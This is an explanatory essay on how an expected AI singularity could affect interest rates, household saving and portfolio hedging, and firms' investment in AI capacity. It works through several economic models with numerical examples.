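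r = ρ + g/σ − variance / (2σ²)

At γ = 4, an extra percentage point of expected growth adds four points to the interest rate. Uncertainty about growth with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points would cancel that increase. A small chance of displacement can cancel it with much less variance, because it makes large losses more likely than a lognormal distribution does, with its thin left tail.

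In models with uninsurable income risk, the interest rate depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. Chow and colleagues allow this person's income to rise more or less than the average when the economy grows, and still conclude that growth raises interest rates. That conclusion holds only if the marginal saver's income and total income move in the same direction. In Chen's main case, the two move in opposite directions, so more growth makes the marginal saver poorer and lowers the interest rate.

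Growth may also fail to reduce marginal utility. If AI brings desirable new products, people may value an extra dollar as much as before, even as they consume more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Alternatively, people may care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. A boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would then leave interest rates unchanged, although the risk of extinction would still raise them.

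That second possibility makes displacement worse, because if only relative consumption matters, a household is worse off whenever its share falls, even if its own consumption rises. The earlier condition for a left-tail event would then loosen from φ(1 + η) < 1 to φ < 1.

### Saving to own the machines

In the models so far, a household's savings do not affect how the gains from AI are divided. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that they do. When AI arrives, it replaces all human labour, and the people who control it receive the wages that workers used to earn. A household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns at that moment:

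household's AI labour = (k/K)^λ ÷ average of (k/K)^λ across all households

Here k is the household's capital and K is the average household's. The parameter λ (lambda) determines how strongly wealth affects a household's share of AI labour. At λ = 0, everyone gets the same amount of AI labour, as if the government had given each worker a machine that earned their old wage. At λ = 1, AI labour is proportional to wealth. If an economy has two households and one is three times as rich as the other, the richer household gets 75% of the AI labour at λ = 1, 90% at λ = 2 and almost 99% at λ = 4.

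In Maresca's model, the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less. Maresca leaves open whether the rich get more because they outbid others or because they have more political influence. Growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year once AI arrives, and γ is set to 1. For the arrival date, Maresca uses forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and by users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus users gave more weight to the near future than Cotra did. The table shows interest rates in the first year, before AI arrives.

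| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from moving λ from 0 to 1. With λ at 0, the one-year rate barely moves. Households expect to be rich, so they spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years and run down their capital. With λ at 1, they start by saving about 80% of output.

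A rough calculation shows why households compete so intensely to save more than each other. With Maresca's settings, the initial capital stock is worth about 9.5 years of consumption, so getting 1% ahead of the others costs a household about a tenth of a year's consumption. If AI then arrives, the household has 1% more AI labour forever. Wages grow by 30% a year, but at γ = 1 marginal utility falls at the same rate, so each year's extra wages are worth only about 1% less than the previous year's, because of impatience. Together, the extra wages are worth about one year's consumption today, or ten times what the household paid. Each percentage point of annual probability that AI arrives therefore initially adds about 10 percentage points to the return on capital. Households respond by cutting their consumption until they are barely willing to cut it further.

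(The calculation assumes that wages and consumption are equal after AI arrives and both start from today's level of consumption.)

In the same calculation with γ = 4, marginal utility falls so quickly after AI arrives that the extra wages are worth less than 1% of a year's consumption, under a tenth of what it costs to get ahead. The race would add less than 0.1 points to the return on capital for each percentage point of probability. Maresca's high interest rates therefore depend on low risk aversion as well as on λ. People who will soon be extremely rich have little reason to compete for a bigger share, unless γ is low or they care about relative wealth.

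The model also produces an unusual gap between the interest rate on bonds and the normal return on capital. Capital improves its owner's position in the race as well as paying a normal return, but bonds pay only interest because Maresca's formula does not count them. People would hold bonds only if they paid more than the normal return on capital, so the interest rate rises even as the extra saving makes capital more plentiful and reduces its normal return. The gap disappears when AI arrives and the race ends.

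All households in the model start with the same wealth and make the same choices, so none gets ahead of the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off if they could agree to save less. Since their wealth is still equal when AI arrives, φ is 1. Each household keeps its full share of a booming economy, and the displacement they saved to avoid never happens. Maresca acknowledges that a saving rate of 80% is extreme and expects borrowing limits, differing beliefs or gradual automation to moderate it.

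### When workers can only buy bonds

Maresca reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates in a second paper in 2026. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields fall modestly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly.

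Workers set the price of bonds in this model. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's explanation that people who depend on wages and cannot invest in risky capital "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They can buy only safe assets, so their extra saving pushes the risk-free rate down. In Andrews and Farboodi's similar summary of the mechanism, good news about AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets and lowers the consumption that bond buyers expect.

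Under the Euler equation, the two groups can require very different interest rates to lend. With β at 0.96 and γ at 4, a household that expects its consumption to grow by 11% a year would lend only at an interest rate of 58%, while a worker who expects consumption to fall by 1% a year would lend at 0.1%. Both may be right about their own futures, and they may even agree about the growth of the whole economy. The market interest rate depends on which of them lends.

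For the interest rate to stay near zero, something must also limit how much the owners of capital borrow. Otherwise they would borrow from workers at almost no interest, buy more risky capital, and bid the rate up. Lenders may refuse to lend them more, or owners may hesitate because borrowing would magnify their losses if AI fell short of expectations. A near-zero rate is most plausible if at least one of these limits is strong.

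### When the rich save more

Interest rates can also fall even if nobody saves out of fear. In Caballero's model, AI shifts income towards capitalists, who save a larger fraction of their wealth as they get richer. Total saving rises, which lowers the return investors require and so helps justify high asset prices.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) traces the idea that the division of income affects saving to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1955 assumed different saving rates for wages and profits. Suppose people save 5% of wages and 40% of profits. If profits rise from 40% to 55% of total income, total saving rises from 19% to about 24% of income, even though neither saving rate has changed. Luigi Pasinetti added in 1962 that workers who save also come to own capital and earn profits. The more capital they own, the less automation moves income away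 from them.

In Caballero's model, optimism about AI first raises interest rates, because companies want to invest and capitalists have to postpone consumption to pay for it. Rates end up lower than at the start only if the economy reaches the high-capital state. Wages are higher in that state, so a low interest rate is a good sign for workers, whereas in Maresca's second model it reflects their fear of losing their income.

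### Which assumptions reverse the results

The models disagree about saving, interest rates and the equity premium, but a single assumption accounts for most of the difference in each pair.

| Models | Opposite results | Assumption mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues and Chen | Interest rates rise or fall | Whether the people who buy bonds expect to be richer or poorer |
| Chow and colleagues and Maresca's 2025 model | Saving falls or rises | Whether wealth decides who controls AI labour |
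| Maresca's 2025 model and his 2026 model | Interest rates rise or fall | Whether workers can buy capital |
| Chen and Maresca's 2026 model | The equity premium is negative or above 20% | Whether workers can buy stocks |
| Chow and colleagues and Caballero | Interest rates end up higher or lower | Whether people save a larger fraction as they get richer |

Interest rates rise in Maresca's 2025 model partly because its formula does not count bonds as wealth, and changing that assumption alone could make them fall. If bonds counted, they would help a household compete for control of AI as much as capital does, so the two assets would have to pay the same return. That return would fall as households built more capital, so the same rush to save would lower interest rates. Bonds should count if people will buy control of AI with money when it arrives, since bonds would then be as useful as any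 other asset that they can sell quickly. Bonds would be useless if only the existing owners of data centres and AI companies benefited.

The equity premium differs between Chen's model and Maresca's second one for a similar reason. Chen's household can buy stocks as a hedge against displacement. Maresca's workers would presumably like that protection too, but they cannot buy stocks, so they crowd into bonds. The people who do hold stocks have the most to lose if AI falls short of expectations.

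Real households fall between these cases. Many own some shares, often through a pension fund, but far fewer than they would need to replace their wages. Blockworks reports that Maresca thinks the two papers' results "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

Slower growth would affect some of these results more than others. It would directly weaken the argument of Chow and colleagues, because the interest rate in it rises with the growth rate, g. In Maresca's second model, the fall in interest rates depends on how workers expect their own incomes to change, and their prospects could be bad even if growth were only 4% or 5%.

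### Should people who expect a singularity save for retirement?

Some people argue that saving for retirement is pointless if a singularity is coming, because everyone will soon be either rich or dead. The two-period example can test this. Suppose a household earns 1 while working and receives a pension of 0.4 in retirement. It still gets no interest and cares equally about both periods. Without a singularity, it saves 30% of its income and consumes 0.7 in each period.

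Now let P be the chance that a boom or an extinction makes its savings worthless to it before it retires. The best saving rate then satisfies

(0.4 + s) / (1 − s) = (1 − P)^(1/γ)

| Chance of boom or extinction before retirement | Saving at γ = 4 | Saving at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 26% (1% a year for 30 years) | 27% | 20% |
| 71% (4% a year for 30 years) | 19% | None |
| 90% | 10% | None |

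At γ = 4, the household should stop saving only if P is above 97%. At γ = 1, the threshold is 60%. So even if the choice is between riches and death, a cautious person needs to be nearly certain of a singularity before they stop saving for a pension. Someone less risk-averse could reasonably stop at a much lower probability.

The argument gets weaker once displacement is possible. Suppose some singularities leave the household alive with its savings but cut its pension from 0.4 to 0.2. At γ = 4, if more than 26% of singularities are like this, the household should save more than 30% of its income. This threshold doesn't depend on the total probability of a singularity. If displacement eliminates the pension, the threshold falls to 3.4%. So a person who thinks a singularity is very likely, and that it would have a one-in-twenty chance of leaving them with only their savings, should save more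 than someone who expects no singularity.

At γ = 4, the household saves more if a singularity might also destroy part of its savings. If displacement halves both the pension and the savings, the threshold drops from 26% to about 12%, because the household is so much poorer that it values what is left even more. Saving becomes pointless only if almost all of the savings would disappear. The kind of assets the household holds can therefore matter as much as how much it saves.

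Savings may remain useful even in a boom. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that it is currently hard to turn money into results, partly because talented people are hard to identify and often care about things other than money. AI that replaces labour would remove these obstacles, so wealth would buy more influence than now. That gives people a reason to save if they care about their relative position. But small savers could still fall behind. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, discusses Thomas Piketty's claim that the fortunes of the rich grow faster because they save more and, above all, because they earn higher returns.

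The example also assumes that any loss of income comes after retirement. A displacement singularity could arrive much earlier and take away the wages the household was planning to save from. Someone who expected to work for another 20 years would have to live on their savings for those years as well, and could no longer add to them. For this household, a high probability of a singularity is a reason to save sooner.

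## Choosing which assets to hold

Most working people's largest asset is their future wages, which economists call human capital. They cannot sell it, and a displacement singularity could destroy much of it. A household can prepare by holding other assets that would be worth more if that happened.

### Insurance at fair odds

In the earlier two-period example, a household earned 1 now and 1 later, with a 1% chance that a singularity would cut its later income to 0.25. It could only save at zero interest, and at γ = 4 it saved 9% of its income.

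Suppose it could also buy a claim that pays $1 if the singularity happens and nothing otherwise, at a fair price of one cent. The household would then choose the same consumption, c, now and in both possible futures. If consumption were lower in one of them, it could move money there at fair odds and gain more utility than it gave up. Its total spending must equal its total income, with each future weighted by its probability:

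c + 0.99c + 0.01c = 1 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.25

This gives c = 0.99625, so the household sets aside 0.375% of its income instead of 9%. It insures its whole loss of 0.75 at a cost of 0.0075, and borrows half the cost to spread it evenly across both periods.

Without the claim, the household can prepare for the singularity only by saving, which also gives it money in every other future. It saves 9% of its income now, ends up with more than it needs in 99 cases out of 100, and still consumes only 0.34 if the singularity happens. Its expected utility is the same as if it consumed 0.948 in both periods. The lack of insurance therefore costs it 4.8% of its consumption, about 13 times its expected loss.

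A household that had already saved 9% would pay up to 52 cents for its first one-cent claim. Even if claims cost five times the fair price, the household would insure more than half of its loss. The natural sellers are the future owners of the AI gains, but nobody could force them to pay later.

### What real assets might pay

Real assets pay both in a singularity and otherwise, so they are less efficient than the claim. The table shows what happens if the household puts all its savings into one asset and cannot borrow. Every asset has an average return of zero, to isolate the effect of its payoff in a singularity. The last column gives the steady consumption that would provide the same expected utility.

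| Asset | Value of $1 invested if the event happens | Saving now | Consumption in the event | Equivalent steady consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No savings | – | 0% | 0.25 | 0.913 |
| Stocks that halve in value | $0.50 | 8.3% | 0.29 | 0.931 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | $1 | 9.0% | 0.34 | 0.948 |
| Broad stock index | $1.50 | 8.6% | 0.38 | 0.959 |
| Listed AI stocks | $2.35 | 7.8% | 0.43 | 0.970 |
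| Private AI equity | $3.25 | 7.1% | 0.48 | 0.977 |
| Private stake that rises tenfold | $10 | 4.4% | 0.69 | 0.991 |
| Fair insurance claim | $100 | 0.4% | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The values for the index and listed AI stocks come from Chen's baseline. Chen does not price private AI equity, so the $3.25 is based on the assumption that its value rises as much as the AI owners' consumption. With these values, listed AI stocks recover almost half of what the household loses by holding bonds instead of fair insurance.

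The household could insure itself fully with listed AI stocks, but it would have to buy stocks worth 55% of one period's income, almost entirely on credit. If a period lasts 30 years, that is more than 16 years' pay, and a moderate fall in share prices could bankrupt the household long before any singularity.

Bonds are safer, but they depend on a government that may be losing its tax base. According to Altiorem's summary of a paper on displacement and diversified portfolios, US federal revenue could fall by 2.6% to 17.4%, depending on the scenario. Inflation-protected bonds would at least keep their value if the government responded by letting prices rise.

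Small investors can now buy some private AI equity. Financial Samurai's *The Main Way To Save Your Children From AI Is To Invest* describes a fund with a $10 minimum that owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The blogger holds it to protect their children from AI. The fund weakens Chen's assumption that households cannot buy such equity, but it doesn't solve the earlier problem of gains going to founders and future companies.

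Land and energy are harder to place in the table. Land would gain value if sites were scarce while everything else became cheap to produce, but homes near offices could lose value if office workers lost their jobs. Owners of power stations would gain from the demand for computing only until competitors built more. The Industrial Revolution is a discouraging precedent for landowners, because most of the new wealth came from factories and railways. Unlike the other assets, a home gives its owner somewhere to live whatever happens to its price.

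### Whether wages behave like a bond

Standard financial advice treats future wages as a safe asset. James Choi of Yale University, quoted by the financial news site Investment Officer, says that US wage growth has almost no correlation with stock returns. Most people's future wages therefore resemble a large bond, so they can put more of their savings into stocks.

Munk (2020), in *A Mean-Variance Benchmark for Household Portfolios over the Life Cycle*, adds human capital to the standard one-period portfolio problem as an asset that its owner cannot sell. If the investor can borrow freely, the best fraction of savings to put in stocks is

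(1 + h) × μ / (γσ²) − h × b

Here h is the value of future wages divided by savings, μ is the extra return expected on stocks, and σ is their volatility. The last term contains b, the average percentage change in the value of future wages when stocks rise by 1%. If b is negative, stocks are a hedge against a fall in the value of future wages, so the investor should hold more of them.

Choi's correlation comes from years without a singularity, so it may miss the most important part of b. Suppose stocks normally vary by 20% a year and wages by 10%, independently of each other, but each year there is a 1% chance that stocks gain 135% and wages permanently fall by 75%. The true correlation is −0.33, but data from before the event would show about zero.

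In this example b is −0.17 and the volatility of stocks, including the event, is 24%. With μ at 5% and γ at 4, a person with no future wages should put 22% of their savings in stocks. If their future wages are worth twice their savings and b is zero, the figure is 65%. With b at −0.17, it rises to 99%. The formula probably understates the value of the hedge, because it measures risk only by variance, which doesn't capture how steeply marginal utility rises after a very large loss.

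The advice reverses if stocks do not pay off when wages disappear. In *Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk*, Nicodano, Bagliano and Fugazza study rare events such as disability and long-term unemployment, which can ruin one worker without moving the stock market. Young workers in their model take less financial risk because they are uncertain how large the loss would be, and the model matches how US investors of different ages behaved between 1992 and 2016 only when it includes this uncertainty. Someone who loses their job to AI ten years before AI profits arrive would be in much the same position.

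Workers threatened by machines also seem to hold fewer stocks in practice. Bhardwaj and Mukherjee, in *Government Investment Stimulus and Household Balance Sheet Externalities*, examined US tax changes that encouraged companies to buy equipment. Routine workers became more likely to lose their jobs, and they reduced the share of their liquid wealth in stocks relative to other workers, though generous unemployment insurance softened this effect. Keeping cash for a layoff is sensible, but it leaves these workers with less of the asset that might benefit from automation.

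In the Cambridge working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, Berg, Danyu-Zhang and colleagues (2026) take up this problem for AI. They cite two older lines of research with opposite implications for how much stock workers should hold. Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh found that good news for shareholders tended to be bad news for the value of future wages, which makes stocks a hedge. Luca Benzoni, Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Robert Goldstein assumed that wages and dividends move together in the long run, so young people's future wages resemble stocks and young people should own fewer stocks. AI would fit the first pattern if it displaces workers, and the second if it creates a boom that eventually raises everyone's pay.

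### Who should buy the hedge

In Chen's baseline, AI stocks return 4.6 percentage points less than bonds in an ordinary year and about 142 points more in a singularity. Each extra dollar in a singularity therefore costs about 3.2 cents. This is roughly three times the fair price, because the typical household already fears a 25% loss and has bid the price up. The table shows how much of this insurance people in the two-period example would buy at each price, now that they can borrow.

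| Later income if the event happens | Cover bought at the fair price | Cover bought at Chen's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 (Chen's typical household) | 0.25 | About 0 |
| 1 (income unaffected) | 0 | Sells 0.26 |
| 2 (income doubles) | Sells 1.00 | Sells 1.26 |

At Chen's price, a household facing a 75% loss insures two thirds of it and still faces roughly the same 25% fall as everyone else. In practice, buying this insurance means holding more AI stocks than the average investor, and selling it means holding fewer. The choice therefore depends on whether AI threatens a person's income more than it threatens other investors' incomes.

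The answer differs greatly between occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) identifies 6.1 million workers, many in clerical jobs, who are highly exposed and would probably find it hard to adapt.

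The people with the most reason to hedge often have the least to invest. Gioino (2026) reports in *AI’s entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers’ retirement plans* that baby boomers own 54% of US stocks, worth more than $25 trillion, while Generation Z's total wealth is only $6 trillion. Retirees have no wages to lose, so AI stocks are mostly an ordinary risk for them, and they have little time to recover from a crash.

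An employee of an AI company may be in the opposite position to a displaced worker. Their salary, bonus, career and shares can all depend on AI doing well. Suppose the employee earns 1 and has savings of 0.3. If AI disappoints, their pay halves and their company's shares fall by 80%. They can then consume 0.56 if their savings are in company shares, or 0.80 if they are in bonds. At γ = 4, an extra dollar is worth about four times as much to them if they hold the shares as if they hold bonds. They should usually sell some of their shares even if they expect the company to succeed.

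Employees whose own work AI could replace are an exception. A programmer at an AI company might lose their job in the same event that makes its shares valuable. The shares would then hedge against losing the job, though they would still add to the programmer's losses if AI fell short of expectations. Similarly, Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) argues that AI risk affects both investors' portfolios and their human capital, and that the two effects may partly offset each other.

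A household's industry matters outside technology too. *From Hollywood to Wall Street* solves a life-cycle model for households in 73 industries and finds that the value of choosing a portfolio well varies between households that differ only in industry. People can also hedge through their choice of career. *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Palazzo, 2026) presents a model in which risk-averse people avoid training for occupations where AI's effect is most uncertain, which lowers employment in the most uncertain occupation by up to 7%. Career choice may be the most useful hedge for a young person with no savings, but much less useful to someone who finished training 20 years ago.

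### How AI stocks could fail as a hedge

Listed companies may not receive the gains from a singularity, but their shares can still offer some protection, because large listed companies own stakes in private AI laboratories and sell them chips and computing power. The hedge also does not have to work every time. If AI stocks have the same average return as bonds, moving some savings into them helps as long as they are worth more than bonds on average in a singularity. If they are worth $2.35 when they succeed and nothing when they fail, the chance of failure has to be below 57%. A household that thinks failure is fairly likely should hold both AI stocks and bonds.

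Past market reactions offer some support. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, compared companies by how much of their workers' work generative AI could do. A portfolio that bought the more exposed companies and sold the less exposed ones earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. But Di Iorio Family Wealth's *What History Says About AI and Your Portfolio* (2026) recounts how an essay imagining an AI-driven economic crisis sent IBM's shares down 13% in one session. Shares in a worker's own employer are therefore a risky hedge, because AI could replace what the company sells as well as its workers.

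Displacement might also reduce consumer spending so much that AI companies lose revenue. The paper summarised by Altiorem estimates losses on US retirement assets of $5.6 trillion to $27.9 trillion across its scenarios, or 11% to 57% of the total. In Chen's singularity, total consumer spending does not fall, because AI owners' extra consumption more than replaces what households cut. If spending did fall that far, stocks would drop just when households needed them, and bonds would be the better hedge. This seems to me the most serious objection, because a household could be displaced in a deep recession without any surge in output.

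 The objection is weaker for a household that splits its savings between the two.

A government might tax AI profits heavily or refuse to honour old ownership claims. If it used the revenue to support displaced workers, the household would lose part of its hedge but would also need it less. If it spent the money elsewhere, the household would lose part of its hedge and get no support from the tax. If property rights collapsed altogether, bonds would fail along with stocks, and only things like a home or useful skills would help.

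AI stocks could also crash without a singularity. The household in the example could afford this. It has put 7.8% of its income into AI stocks, so an 80% crash would cost it about 6% of a period's income, and it would still have its wages. The same crash could be disastrous for a retiree who lives on savings, or for someone who works in AI and also loses their job.

Concentrating savings in AI stocks adds risk that diversification would remove. The yearly cost is roughly ½ × γ × w² × σ², where w is the fraction of savings moved from a broad index into AI stocks and σ is the volatility of AI stocks relative to the index. If σ is 25% and γ is 4, moving 10% of savings costs about 0.1% of savings a year, moving 20% costs 0.5%, and moving half costs 3.1%. A modest extra holding therefore costs little. Many savers already have a large holding, since the ten largest mutual funds in US workplace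 pensions have an average of 38% in technology and communications, according to Gioino.

Households that ask a chatbot for help choosing assets may end up with portfolios that are too concentrated. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan found in *AI Managed Household Portfolios* that AI models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose shares had recently risen, and that the models selected these companies mainly because of the media attention they received. The portfolios did not appear to earn statistically significant abnormal returns.

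### Investing in order to give

Some philanthropists buy AI stocks so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly, a strategy called mission hedging. A donor who funds AI safety research might expect each dollar to do more good when progress is rapid, even if the donor's own income is secure.

Suppose a dollar given in that world does B times as much good as the same dollar given otherwise. At fair odds, the donor should arrange to have B^(1/γ) times as much money there, where γ now measures how quickly extra donations become less useful. If B is 4, the donor should have 1.4 times as much at γ = 4 and four times as much at γ = 1. The donor therefore wants to be richer in that world than otherwise, while a household buying fair insurance only wants to avoid being poorer there, whatever its γ.

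The donor also needs the money earlier than a household does, because safety research has to happen before a singularity, while a household can use its gains afterwards. The donor's shares must therefore rise while there is still time to spend the proceeds. Faster progress leaves less time for both investment and research. If it left too little time for extra research to matter, B could fall below 1, and the donor would have a reason to hold fewer AI stocks, even though a household facing displacement would still want them.

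## Deciding how much a firm should invest in AI capacity

For a company that sells AI, a singularity is a right-tail event, because it makes the company's product far more valuable. The company has to decide how many data centres to build before it knows whether a singularity will happen. Wachter and Wachter model this decision, then use the model to infer from companies' actual spending what they must believe about AI.

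Wachter and Wachter build on *Rare Booms and Disasters in a Multisector Endowment Economy* (Tsai and Wachter, 2016), which used rare events to explain why shares in fast-growing companies had earned less on average than cheaper "value" shares, despite being riskier. In an endowment economy, output arrives each year without companies deciding what to build, and Wachter and Wachter add that decision to the model.

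### What the chance of a boom is worth to a firm

The model has an AI sector and a non-AI sector. Each one's output is

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is capital, z is productivity and α, capital's share of income, is one third. Each year there is a probability p that a boom multiplies the AI sector's z by a factor b. The non-AI sector never booms. Firms choose next year's capital before they know whether a boom is coming, and should keep building until the last dollar of capital just covers its cost:

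α × (z/K)^(1−α) × Ω = r + δ, where Ω = 1 − p + p × b^(1−α)

Here r is the return that investors require and δ is the rate at which capital wears out or becomes obsolete. Wachter and Wachter set them at 15% and 25%, so each dollar of AI capital has to bring in 40 cents a year. Ω (omega) is the factor by which a possible boom raises the expected output of an extra dollar of capital. Solving for K gives

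K = z × [αΩ / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α))

The table uses their boom size, b = 2.69.

| Probability of a boom next year | Ω | Extra capital the firm should build |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.009 | 1.4% |
| 4% | 1.037 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 1.093 | 14% |
| 50% | 1.467 | 78% |

A small chance of a boom barely changes the firm's investment plan. In the earlier two-period example, a household saved 9% of its income because of a 1% chance of losing three quarters of its later income. The firm reacts much less because it values a dollar equally in every future, while the household needs money far more if it loses that income.

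Once a boom has happened, the last dollar of capital brings in 77 cents instead of 40, and the firm should expand until that figure falls back to 40 cents, which takes 2.69 times as much capital. Models of rare disasters usually assume that the disaster destroys capital and productivity in equal proportion, so surviving firms have no reason to change their investment. A boom, by contrast, leaves firms with too little capital, so they rush to build more.

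### Reading beliefs from spending

Five companies are building most of the AI capacity. The table shows their capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The October figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which compiles the companies' latest guidance.

| Company | 2022 | 2026 (Wachter and Wachter) | 2026 (October guidance) | 2027 (Wachter and Wachter) | Implied productivity jump |
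|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 200 | 220 | 285 | 2.0 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 175 | 170 | 250 | 3.6 |
| Meta | 31 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 | 2.5 |
| Oracle | 5 | 65 | – | 105 | 6.1 |
| Total | 155 | 755 | 720–740 (without Oracle) | 1,090 | 2.7 |

Wachter and Wachter put total spending for 2024–2027 at $2,452 billion, including $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. To find the starting stock of capital, they assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced capital that had worn out. With depreciation of 25% a year, the starting stock is $620 billion.

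They then treat the whole surge as a response to one boom that happened before 2024. In the first year, firms replace what has worn out and expand their capital by the factor b. In the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger stock each year:

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (b − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × b]

The solution is b ≈ 2.69. Of the total, $155 billion is the first year's replacement, about $1,050 billion is expansion, and about $1,250 billion is for maintaining the larger stock. The required return doesn't appear in the equation, because it affects the desired capital before and after the boom equally and cancels out.

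Using the latest company guidance, from October, raises b only to 2.73. The midpoint for the four companies other than Oracle is $730 billion, $40 billion above Wachter and Wachter's figure. The 2027 estimate is more of a concern because it makes up 44% of the total and no company had published a figure for that year. Wachter and Wachter based it on contracts, leases and revenue targets. If spending stayed at $755 billion in 2027, b would be 2.4, but that seems unlikely. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" next year, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in total, close to the $985 billion in the table.

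Other assumptions matter more. Wachter and Wachter report the 15% depreciation case below, and the other values come from applying their equations to different inputs. Readers can try their own inputs in a spreadsheet, the *AI transition calculator* (Wachter and Wachter).

| Assumption | Implied productivity jump |
|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's main case | 2.7 |
| AI capital loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2 |
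| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and continued unchanged | 4.4 |
| Count Elon Musk's xAI and smaller data-centre companies too | 2.9 |
| Capital builds up year by year as the money is spent | 3.5 |
| Required return fell from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
| Required return rose from 15% to 20% | 3.2 |
| Managers already see a 50% chance of another boom of the same size | 1.9 |

The depreciation rate is hard to settle. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years, and the rest to data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the data centres last 20 years, the average depreciation rate is about 13% a year, which implies a jump of only 2.1. But Amazon shortened the official life of some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was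 advancing so quickly, and some estimates give heavily used AI chips only two to three years. Wachter and Wachter keep b at 2.69 even when they test the 15% rate, arguing that b represents a real change in productivity and not an accounting result. That is hard to accept, because they calculate b directly from an equation that includes the depreciation rate.

Not all of the money is for AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results but delivers strong cloud* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. Removing such items from recent spending lowers the estimate, but removing warehouses and offices from the 2022 figure raises it. The second effect is larger if non-AI spending has stayed roughly constant, as in the third row.

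A firm builds more capital if AI has become more productive or if the firm expects it to soon, and it is impossible to tell which from spending alone. As the last row of the table shows, a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold boom next year would justify the same amount of capital even if no boom had happened yet. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that such anticipation would lower their estimate.

### Three scenarios, including a "singularity"

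Wachter and Wachter assume that booms of the same size can happen again after 2027, with a 50% chance in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | AI's share of output afterwards | Gain in GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

"Singularity" here means that two further booms arrive. The one-in-four chance of this is an assumption, based on neither the investment data nor any measurement of AI progress.

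The GDP gains are far smaller than the productivity jumps because the AI sector starts at about 3% of the economy. One boom multiplies that 3% by 2.7 and adds about 5% to GDP, while three booms multiply it by nearly 20 and add 58%. The 58% gain is close to the 50% rise in output in Chen's main case, but it is spread over seven years and averages about 7% a year. Even with ordinary growth added, that is well below the 20% a year that Nordhaus used to define a singularity.

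Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, but the annual probability this implies depends on which event is uncertain. If the chance of at least one boom during the two years is 50%, the annual probability is 29%, and the chance of the singularity scenario falls to 9%.

| Annual chance of a boom in 2029 and 2030 | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity | Average gain in GDP by 2030 |
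|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 29% | 50% | 41% | 9% | 16% |
| 4% | 92% | 8% | 0.2% | 7% |

Even the moderate scenario is much more optimistic than some economists' estimates. Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's calculation, based on the tasks AI can do, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more optimistic and predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which they translate into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. That would take about three further booms, one more than in the singularity scenario.

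### The probability after 2030

For years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use the 4% annual probability of a boom, p, described earlier. At that probability, booms alone would produce the 7% dividend growth that share prices imply. If 2 points of the 7% came from ordinary growth, p would be 3%. But the 7% is for the whole stock market, including companies that sell no AI. If those companies' dividends grow more slowly, AI companies' dividends must grow faster and p must be higher.

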